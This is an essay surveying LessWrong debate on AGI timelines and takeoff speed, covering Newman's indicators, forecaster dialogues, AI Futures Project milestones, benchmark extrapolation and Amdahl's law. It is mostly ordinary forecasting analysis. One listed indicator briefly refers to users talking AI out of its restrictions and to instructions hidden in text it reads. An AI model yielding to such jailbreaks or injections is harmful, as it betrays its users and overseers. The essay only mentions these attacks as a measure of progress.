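# Estimating when AGI will arrive: the LessWrong discussion and the indicators that would change estimates of timelines and takeoff speed

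## The question on LessWrong and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive or economic work people do. Forecasters have been predicting when it will arrive since at least the 1980s, and their predictions still differ by decades. Much of the debate takes place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Its members use the term "AI timeline" for a person's estimate, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated milestone. They have also long asked which observations should change these estimates, since people who have to plan can't wait until AGI arrives.

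Steve Newman, who writes the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, tried to answer that in January 2025 in the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The post is a lightly edited copy of *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which he had published on 6 January. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced o3, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its scores in mathematics and programming had persuaded many people that AGI was near. Newman noticed that everyone seemed to know whether AGI was near, but that they disagreed with each other.

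He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs created later. He chose that threshold because it is roughly where he expects world-changing effects, good or bad, to begin. An AI that could do the work but cost more than the worker would not qualify. Read literally, the definition also excludes an AI that can only do office work, because much economic activity is physical.

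### Newman's indicators

Newman wrote two scenarios and looked for where they differ. The first is the slowest path he could make a good argument for, leaving aside catastrophes and a deliberate pause. In it, AI has become part of everyday life by 2035 without radically changing society. The second is the fastest path he could put forward seriously, and even there he found AGI before the end of 2028 hard to imagine without a run of luck. Each difference that an outsider could soon observe gave him an indicator, meaning something observable whose value should depend on which path the world is on. For example, both scenarios include better scores on mathematics benchmarks, but they differ in whether that ability carries over to messier work, so better scores alone are not enough to tell the two paths apart.

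Newman thought the most important question was probably how far AI is speeding up AI research itself, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. For the public he listed these:

- Reasoning models keep improving through 2025, with at least one more major step after o3. They prove reliable in ordinary use, and the training methods carry over from mathematics and code to tasks without clear right answers.
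- AI handles work that doesn't fit into a chat window. Newman's example is drafting a marketing campaign, for which the AI has to dig product information, brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns out of a company's own files.
- AI makes fewer silly mistakes and becomes harder to fool, whether by users who talk it out of its restrictions or by instructions hidden in the text it reads.
- Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, come into wide use on the internet or company networks, and can hold to a plan and adapt it over several hours.
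- People give AI longer and longer tasks and find the wait and the cost worthwhile.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts who rearrange their work around AI, because AI now adapts to the job much as a new employee would.
- A company releases a model larger than its contemporaries, preferably before the end of 2025, that is better on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.5.
- Capital spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
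- Researchers make at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models. Newman suspected that AGI within three or four years would need one that lets AI learn continuously and one that gives it "knowledge in the world", such as notes and to-do lists that it keeps for itself.

He wrote that if AGI is only a few years away, observers should see major progress on many items on the list in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. That progress should include a fundamentally new technique each year, not just an impressive new model. He would count slow, unreliable progress on several items as strong evidence that AGI is not close.

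The test leaves some room for judgment. Newman allowed that AI might fall short in one or two respects and make up for it with speed, breadth of knowledge or the ability to try a problem a thousand times. He also would not count slow adoption against a fast path if regulation or entrenched interests caused it, provided they did not slow the development of AI itself. But he thought that if inertia kept firms from using AI, the AI might still not be very flexible. Two people could therefore score the same adoption figures differently if they disagreed about why adoption was slow.

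### Earlier attempts on the forum

Newman joined a discussion that goes back to at least 2011. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *AI Timelines*, lists well over a hundred posts. One of them, from August 2020, is a thread in which every answer had to forecast human-level AGI as a probability distribution over the years to 2100, with room for "later or never". A distribution gives more information than a single date, because two people can share a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive, even if one thinks it might come next year and the other thinks that is nearly impossible. The organisers combined the thread's distributions, weighting them by readers' votes, and got a median of June 2047.

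Collecting distributions shows how far people disagree but is less good at showing why. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue published on LessWrong in November 2023, three forecasters discussed the reasons for their disagreement: Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. To make sure they were disagreeing about the same thing, they each estimated the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

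Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same method. Both estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, allowing for better algorithms, and then when a company would have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower, partly because he expected a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones to be enough. Erdil gave only even odds that a model of this kind captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. His estimate of 40 years therefore came largely from doubt about the calculation the other two relied on.

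The three were looking for cruxes, the forum's term for questions whose answers would change what someone concludes. Many real disagreements are not cruxes. Kokotajlo conceded to Cotra that he had underestimated how much tedious work it takes to get AI into use, and how half-heartedly companies would pursue the fastest route. But he thought this moved his dates by only a few years, so it could not be their main disagreement. Transfer learning was a better candidate. An AI that trained on one genre of video game and then very quickly learned another would have moved all three towards shorter timelines. An observation is therefore worth watching for as an indicator if it bears on a question that people's estimates depend on.

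A year later, on 23 December 2024 and two weeks before Newman's post, Kaj Sotala asked the forum for the strongest arguments for very short timelines, say five years or less. He wrote that many people there held such views, but that the support he had seen was often just "I've thought about this a lot", the beliefs of AI company employees, or a feeling about recent progress. He wanted someone to go through the limitations of existing models and explain how researchers would overcome them. He also pointed out that most AI researchers seemed to disagree with the forum. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate for an even chance of AGI was either 23 or 92 years away, depending on how the question was worded.

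In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

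Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. They note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question, unlike the tasks question, followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and whichever job the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make a person more cautious than reading the phrase "every task" does, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

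The survey contains another effect of the same sort, which a difference in meaning cannot explain because both questions concern the same event. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents a probability and asked for the year, the even-odds date for machines doing every task was 17 years away. When they gave respondents a number of years and asked for the probability, the date was 34 years away.

I think these numbers show that a timeline means little unless the forecaster specifies which milestone it refers to. I also think researchers' medians are weak evidence for or against short timelines if rephrasing the question can double the predicted wait. The survey paper includes a caveat that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

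The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is an example of the first of these. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast as 2050 for the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

When AGI arrives and how fast AI improves around that point are separate questions. On LessWrong, "timelines" means how long it will take to reach a milestone, and "takeoff speed" means how quickly AI goes from one stated high level of capability to a much higher one. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 followed by twenty years of gradual improvement, or AGI in 2060 followed within months by AI far more capable than any human. Newman's question is about timelines.

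Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at practically everything. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, starts much earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends with AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks.

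Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but he chose it over 5% because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and over 50% because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. World output is $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to human labour, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year.

The length of takeoff depends on the definition. Davidson's best guess was three years from 20% to 100%, and then less than one year from AGI to superintelligence, so someone who fully agreed with him could accurately report either figure. Takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins when human-level AI arrives, whereas in Davidson's sense it ends there, so people could observe a takeoff in Davidson's sense before AGI exists. Davidson preferred his definition because he thought people disagreed more about the earlier period, between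 AI that is hugely useful but still below human level and AI that matches people.

Some writers use other endpoints. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a "superhuman gap", which opens once AI is able to do 90% of the jobs in knowledge work and closes once AI clearly surpasses the most brilliant people in 90% of fields. The post gives even odds that the gap will last less than four years.

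Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but their answers can be related. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoff. Kokotajlo is not sure that this is right. He reasons that if AGI takes a long time, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

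### Milestones more exact than AGI

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI, except as a loose label for a set of milestones that it defines separately. Three of these milestones come up often in the debate.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described an Automated Coder (AC) as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, a company that replaced all its coders with the AC, and used 5% of its computing power to run it, would get as much coding done as it would with human coders who had no AI. Because this compares AI alone with people alone, engineers could still be useful at that point, and the company might do best with both. Forecasters treat AC as an early milestone. Kokotajlo's median for it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was mid-2028.

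Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing a direction, deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power and working out what the results mean. The project calls this skill research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has enough of it to automate AI research completely. To qualify, a system must be an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a human staff whose members were all as skilled as the top researcher.

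A SAR might still be poor at law or accountancy. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project makes this precise by imagining the system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it would only need to handle any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. TED-AI could therefore arrive well before AGI in Newman's sense, which covers the whole economy and requires AI to be cheaper than the people it replaces.

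The project places the far end of takeoff at artificial superintelligence, an AI that would be twice as far above the best people at almost any cognitive task as those people are above the median professional. Its forecasters usually measure takeoff from AC to either TED-AI or superintelligence, so, like Davidson, they start measuring before AI has matched people at all cognitive tasks.

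## The case that AGI is near and takeoff will be fast

People who expect AGI within a few years often expect a fast takeoff too, and largely for the same reason. AI research is itself cognitive work, and much of it is programming, which AI already does comparatively well. If AI takes over enough of this work, better AI should arrive sooner, and the better AI can then take over more of the work. The argument has four premises, and for each one there is an observation that would refute it:

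1. AI is automating coding and research tasks inside AI companies, not just on tests. This would be false if test scores kept rising while the companies still needed people for nearly all the same tasks.
2. The skills AI still lacks, such as working reliably for weeks or judging which idea is worth pursuing, are improving too. Several generations of models that scored better but needed as much supervision as before would refute this.
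3. Automating these tasks speeds up AI research as a whole. This would be false if researchers got several times as much done but models went on improving at the old pace, or if extra computing power explained all of the acceleration.
4. The speedup outruns the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. This would be false if AI did more and more of the research and progress still settled back to its old pace.

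Someone who accepts the claims about AI's skills but not those about research speed might expect AGI soon but a slow takeoff, perhaps because experiments need more chips than companies can get. The premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

The claim about coding and research tasks has the most direct support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR also interviewed staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that one researcher used to need a day or two to write the code for some ideas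 and get the experiments running. With AI's help, he was willing to try more of them. Another sometimes gave AI agents ten ideas at once to implement and test.

Whether this speeds up research as a whole depends on what holds research back. In the comments under Newman's post, one reader argued that AI could help without being brilliant, because doing fairly banal work extremely fast and cheaply might be enough. The reader roughly estimated that two-fifths of progress in leading models had come from spending more on training, one-fifth from cheaper hardware and two-fifths from better algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments, and AI could multiply the labour. Running fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a year, each busy a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000, which is comparable to salaries at AI companies. That model wasn't good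 enough for the job, but its cost suggests that AI workers need not be prohibitively expensive to run.

The same reader gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would help an AI company's researchers as much as working ten times faster would. Progress would speed up by less than ten times, though. Another commenter replied that a shortage of computing power, not of engineers, was holding up experiments, and that AI might double the speed of research at most. The first reader thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that scarce computing power would cancel most of the benefit.

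### Newman's fast scenario

The fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* shows how these premises could play out together. From 2018 to 2023, AI companies made progress mainly by training larger models on more data, but good text was becoming harder to find. In Newman's scenario, they solve this with synthetic (machine-generated) data. He took the success of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as a sign that this could work. A company with enough computing power could then create whatever data it needed.

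AI tools would meanwhile make the engineers who build the training systems more productive. Computing power would then substitute for talent as well as data, and Newman concluded that it would become the only input a company needed for progress. Computing power would also be easier to expand, because generating data and running many experiments in parallel doesn't require one enormous data centre, and companies could build smaller ones wherever they found electricity.

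Newman expected an awkward period in which AI was far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding problems but still poor at tasks such as setting a research agenda. Human creativity would still limit progress, but researchers could run so many experiments that they would make discoveries partly by chance, including the yearly breakthroughs on Newman's list of indicators. At least one of these breakthroughs would have to let AI handle messy problems that can't be separated from their real-world setting. Newman wrote that the fast scenario required this, but that he had no clear idea how it could happen quickly.

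His doubts about AGI before the end of 2028 came from a rough calculation. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and o3 was expected about 22 months later, in January 2025. He counted one major breakthrough in that time, the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve a model's written-out reasoning. He thought AGI would need several more breakthroughs and so should take at least another 44 months, until September 2028. Bigger budgets and help from AI might shorten the wait, but companies were also using up the easily available data, chips and talent.

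To get AGI sooner, Newman thought that more or less all of the following would have to happen:

- Researchers make several major, unexpected advances within about two years, and these fix the right weaknesses, such as the inability to learn continuously.
- Small improvements in training push AI past thresholds, so that it suddenly becomes much better at long-term planning or at resisting trickery.
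- Algorithms become efficient so quickly that companies can deploy AGI on a massive scale despite the limits on chip production.

One breakthrough in 22 months is weak evidence for a rate. The requirement for massive deployment also arises partly because Newman's definition of AGI covers so much of the economy. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could work inside one company's data centres, so someone could accept Newman's doubts about 2028 and still expect a SAR before then. In a later comment, Newman wrote that the world was in the awkward period he had described and closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, though AI still lacked taste and high-level judgement.

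### Lifland's argument from benchmarks and gaps

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave Sotala a more quantitative argument. Instead of counting breakthroughs, he started from a test that AI was close to mastering and asked what would still separate it from real research work. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland chose AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would in a world without any AI newer than 2024. He argued that this would take almost complete automation of research engineering, along with research taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company.
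2. Extrapolate the most relevant benchmark. He used RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. From the trend in scores and the history of other benchmarks, he gave roughly even odds that AI would reach the top of its range by the end of 2025.
3. List the gaps between the benchmark and the endpoint. Real tasks take longer, give worse feedback and involve larger bodies of code, and AI also has to do them much more cheaply or quickly than people do. Lifland left room for gaps he hadn't thought of.
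4. Estimate how long it would take to close the gaps at the 2024 pace of progress. Then adjust for the expected growth in computing power and for the help that AI gives researchers along the way.
5. Allow for a short final stretch. AI that speeds up research fivefold might already count as AGI by some definitions, and a stricter definition might add only a year or so.

Lifland concluded that AI could quite plausibly provide the large research speedup by the end of 2028, and that a much earlier date wasn't crazy.

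The result depends heavily on the size of the gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches the top of the benchmark at the end of 2025 and that closing the gaps would take four years at the 2024 pace. If progress is a third faster on average, the gaps close in three years, at the end of 2028. If they would take ten years at the 2024 pace, the same speedup closes them in mid-2033. Lifland called the size of the gaps the most important and most uncertain part of the argument. He accepted that people with longer timelines could choose larger gaps and that the limited data would not come close to refuting them. He also granted that his method would be weaker if nearly all important progress came from new paradigms, because steady gains on existing tasks would then be weaker evidence about what was still missing.

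He liked the argument partly because it would improve with time, as harder benchmarks showed how quickly AI was closing the gaps. The argument doesn't always shorten timelines. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of this argument, according to his comment quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

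### Kokotajlo's reply to doubters

Lifland's method works only if AI is closing the gaps at a measurable speed. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Newman's post, saw almost no progress on the skills he considered most important. He wrote that AI had produced no real innovations, was unreliable, struggled with unfamiliar problems, and gained much less than people did from spending longer on a problem.

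Kokotajlo replied that a skill can improve steadily without appearing to. He asked readers to suppose that GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at such skills, GPT-3 three below, GPT-4 two below and o1 one below. If these skills follow a normal distribution, GPT-2 would have beaten about 3 people in 100,000, GPT-3 about 1 in 740, GPT-4 about 1 in 44 and o1 about 1 in 6. After three equal steps, o1 would still be worse than most people, and someone waiting for original discoveries would see none.

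He compared this with the early spread of COVID. If every country that has tested for the disease finds a few cases and exponential growth, people in a country that hasn't tested should assume it is spreading there too, even if they don't know anyone who is ill. Similarly, he argued that because nearly every benchmark showed rapid progress, including METR's benchmarks for working independently, the unmeasured skills were probably improving too.

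This reply shows that Ruthenis's observations are compatible with steady progress, but they are equally compatible with no progress. The evidence for progress comes from the comparison with the benchmarks, which works only if the unmeasured skills resemble the measured ones. Ruthenis doubted that they do, because he thought AI was getting better at filling in stored templates. That would raise benchmark scores without enabling AI to build a new understanding of an unfamiliar problem.

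Kokotajlo asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, and Ruthenis first suggested that AI would have to invent a new field of science. Kokotajlo objected that by then there probably wouldn't be much time left to do anything about it. He proposed tests that AI might pass earlier:

- Kokotajlo, who doesn't code, can use AI agents in place of hired programmers. He describes a website or a machine-learning experiment in a chat, and the agents produce it at least as quickly and as well as a competent professional would.
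- AI is as good as Ruthenis at mathematical problems and puzzles. It has to match him on almost any particular problem, including ones new to both of them, and not just on average.
- AI takes Kokotajlo's documents on a research agenda in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and carries out the work by itself. It may talk to him for 20 minutes a day and returns with a write-up of the results.

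Ruthenis proposed testing whether AI can solve harder and harder research problems the longer it thinks, essentially without limit, while needing little or no extra human attention. He guessed that AI would pass this test and Kokotajlo's research test at about the same time. He would count passing Kokotajlo's test as some evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not necessarily as evidence that existing training methods lead to AGI. The two could therefore still disagree about AGI after an AI passed it.

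### The forecast of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had given only even odds of a SAR before 2029.

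The most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

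*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But researchers may not notice a bottleneck until they reach it. A more demanding test, suggested by 凤凰网, is whether AI helps developers release the next model sooner and whether that model then shortens the following development cycle too.

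Some people who share the general view think the group went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies made no effort to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

The record of past forecasts doesn't clearly favour either side of that disagreement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little progress. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project also expected too much progress in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's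 pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

People who hold this view have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that AI might manage eight-hour software tasks by August of that year. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump, and Greenblatt roughly halved his odds of very short timelines. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because its forecasters had come to expect less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier again, after AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected.

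The same kinds of evidence could move these estimates later again. The largest shift would come from finding that AI accounts for much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this likely, because Anthropic has probably also increased its computing power for experiments faster than before. He also infers from a survey of OpenAI researchers that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

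Such a finding might not move the group's dates by decades. Lifland and colleagues projected a SAR in mid-2028 by extrapolating Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. But they noted that those reports may be too optimistic, and Tadepalli's objection also applies to the reports.

The forecast for TED-AI also depends on a step that METR didn't examine. As Tadepalli points out, a speedup in AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. If a SAR arrived in 2027 and its successors were still poor at law or accountancy several years later, the group would have been right about automated research but wrong about how quickly it leads to TED-AI. If 2027 ends without a SAR, the group's main forecast will have failed, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development,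 in which case the missed date would be little evidence of whether the group was right.

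## The case that AGI is further off or will arrive gradually

People who doubt that AGI is near often make several claims at once. One is that AI lacks abilities nobody yet knows how to give it, which would delay every milestone. Another is that automating part of a research job does little to speed up research, which would remove the acceleration that most short timelines depend on. A third is that even if AI soon automates AI research, this may not make it an expert in law, medicine or management. In that case, there could be a long wait between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separately expects takeoff to be gradual whenever it comes.

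### Abilities that AI may lack

Newman made an early version of the first claim in 2023, in comments he posted as snewman under the dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil. He wrote that an AI would have to remember its earlier decisions, and to explore, draft and revise, to complete a software project that takes a reasonably skilled engineer a week. Language models had no memory beyond the text in their context window, and they were trained to produce finished work in a single pass. Developers had a huge supply of finished text to train on but no comparable record of the days of false starts behind it. Newman expected researchers to solve this eventually, but probably not by 2027.

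He also cited his own experience as evidence that being brilliant at hard, well-defined problems isn't enough. He won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) while at school, and had been programming for almost ten years. He wrote that he would still have been little use to an engineering team, because he didn't know how to plan a project, organise a large codebase or work out what a badly written specification meant.

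By January 2025, reasoning models, which are trained on machine-generated chains of reasoning, had supplied part of what was missing. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman described a slow scenario in which this training works only where answers are easy to check. In that scenario, models keep setting records in mathematics and coding, but people have to separate a self-contained problem from the rest of their work before AI can help with it. Problems that take a person more than a few hours remain especially hard for AI, because nobody knows how to train the strategy and taste needed to choose among so many possible steps.

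In this scenario, agents can't find the information they need, handle changes of plan poorly and fall for scams. Commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. Larger models contain more knowledge, but they don't improve on their predecessors as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3. Fixing the weaknesses takes breakthroughs as big as reasoning models, and these breakthroughs come only every few years. Each model's built-in knowledge is also out of date by the time the model is released, so an AI doing AI research lacks built-in knowledge of the newest techniques.

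Agents have already progressed further than they do in the slow scenario. By 2026 one Anthropic researcher was sometimes giving them ten ideas at once. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on predictions for the year, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, a year after every model had failed the hardest problem. Agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Success in mathematics is consistent with the slow scenario, since proofs are easy to check. But open questions take mathematicians far longer than a few hours, so at least in mathematics, AI has progressed faster on long problems than it does in that scenario.

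The gap between models' performance on tidy and messy work has been more persistent. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks and lists the nature of this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

AI companies pay PhDs, doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the specific skills they want a model to have. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats this as a sign that AI still lacks the core ability to learn that an AGI must have, and so as a reason to expect slightly longer timelines. This is weak evidence, because buying examples may just be the quickest way to improve a product, and a rich company could cover many valuable skills that way without solving the general problem of learning.

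### Ruthenis's argument about templates

Thane Ruthenis, who exchanged comments with Kokotajlo on Newman's post, had an explanation for why AI did well on tests but much worse elsewhere. He thought a language model worked from the top down, by retrieving the stored template that best matched a problem and filling in the details. People can also work from the bottom up, by building a new model of the actual problem and correcting it as they go. Sometimes they notice that the new model is worth keeping for other problems. Ruthenis thought AI was unreliable because it couldn't correct itself in this way, and produced no innovations because it couldn't recognise a new template when it had one.

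Ruthenis compared the two methods to colouring in an irregular shape. A pencil can fill it in directly, while a collage of paper cut-outs needs far more pieces as the outline gets more complicated. With enough pieces the results look the same, so he accepted that templates could in principle match human thinking. But he thought this would take a prohibitive amount of resources, and that progress might even level off around GPT-4. AI has since gone well past GPT-4, so either templates take far fewer resources than he guessed or AI relies on them less than he thought.

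Kokotajlo asked why a model trained to solve mathematical problems wouldn't learn bottom-up reasoning, given how useful it would be. Ruthenis wasn't sure, but suggested that the initial training on text might fix the template habit too deeply for later training, which uses less compute, to undo, or that the design of language models might be the cause. Kokotajlo also doubted that the distinction was sharp. His simpler explanation for failures on unfamiliar problems was that AI has had less practice at them, just as people are better at things they have done a lot.

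The theory is hard to test from outside because a large enough stock of templates would give the same answers as real understanding. Ruthenis's first test, inventing a new field of science, was meant to be impossible to fake. Kokotajlo objected that the result would come too late to be useful, and another commenter wasn't sure that people had invented a new field in the previous five years.

Ruthenis said he would move strongly towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI passed his second test, which requires it to solve ever harder research problems with little extra supervision. The AI must also gain much more from extra serial computation than from extra parallel computation. Serial computation is one long train of thought in which each step builds on the last, and parallel computation is many separate attempts at once.

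Without this condition, o3 might have passed already, by generating thousands of answers and returning the most common one. He wouldn't accept mathematics benchmarks either, because a model could keep generating candidate proofs and discarding those that failed an internal check, which takes persistence but no strategy. He suggested using METR's tasks instead, and comparing an AI's results with up to a million tokens (word fragments) of reasoning to its results with up to a billion.

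The 2026 proofs therefore don't pass the test by themselves. Ruthenis said mathematics would convince him if a model's written reasoning showed it approaching a problem strategically. But the proofs do make it hard to defend his early 2025 claim that language models hadn't originated a single innovation.

In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI. He thought he would be quickly proven wrong if agents began to displace experienced software engineers in 2025 or 2026, but that evidence for his view would build up slowly, as this failed to happen year after year. In September 2025, in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, but still gave about a 20% chance that they would become a transformative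 technology or even cause human extinction.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup if AI gets very good at some research tasks and stays poor at others. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI does all of it instantly, the other half still takes half a week. The researcher works twice as fast, and further improvement in AI coding can't increase that. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

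| Share of the work that AI does | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In Newman's slow scenario, the speedup at AI companies is also a factor of two. There, AI speeds up people looking for conceptual breakthroughs but doesn't produce any itself. The actual speedup may already exceed that limit. If AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, it has probably more than doubled the speed of researchers' own work, because progress also depends on computing power. Tadepalli doubts that the speedup is that large.

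The table also shows how Amdahl's law could be consistent with a fast takeoff. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 90% multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by another ten. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, as AI takes over the last few tasks. A small speedup today is therefore weak evidence that later speedups will be small.

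Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025) applied the law to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The forecasters had estimated how long people would need for each step towards superintelligence without AI's help or more computing power. They estimated 95 years for the last step, from AI vastly better than the best human AI researchers to AI much better than people at everything. They expected it to take far less time with AI's help, because AI would by then be making research 250 times as fast, rising to 2,000 times. At 250 times, 95 years shrinks to about four and a half months. But if a tenth of the work got no faster, the overall speedup could never exceed 10 times, and the step would take at least nine and a half years.

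Newman thought some parts of AI research would be hard to speed up. Improving a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, as well as running experiments. In a discussion headed *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, he imagined 200 such activities, with AI vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and not much help with the other 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the workload, and AI does them no faster than people do, research can go at most 100 times as fast. If AI were only as good as people at those 10 but worked 30 times as fast, the limit would rise to 3,000 times.

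The forecasters answered the general objection by arguing that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if each experiment took as long to run as before. Newman accepted that good choices could make up for some slow steps, but not all. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only after it was good at running them, so the speedup from better choices would come late.

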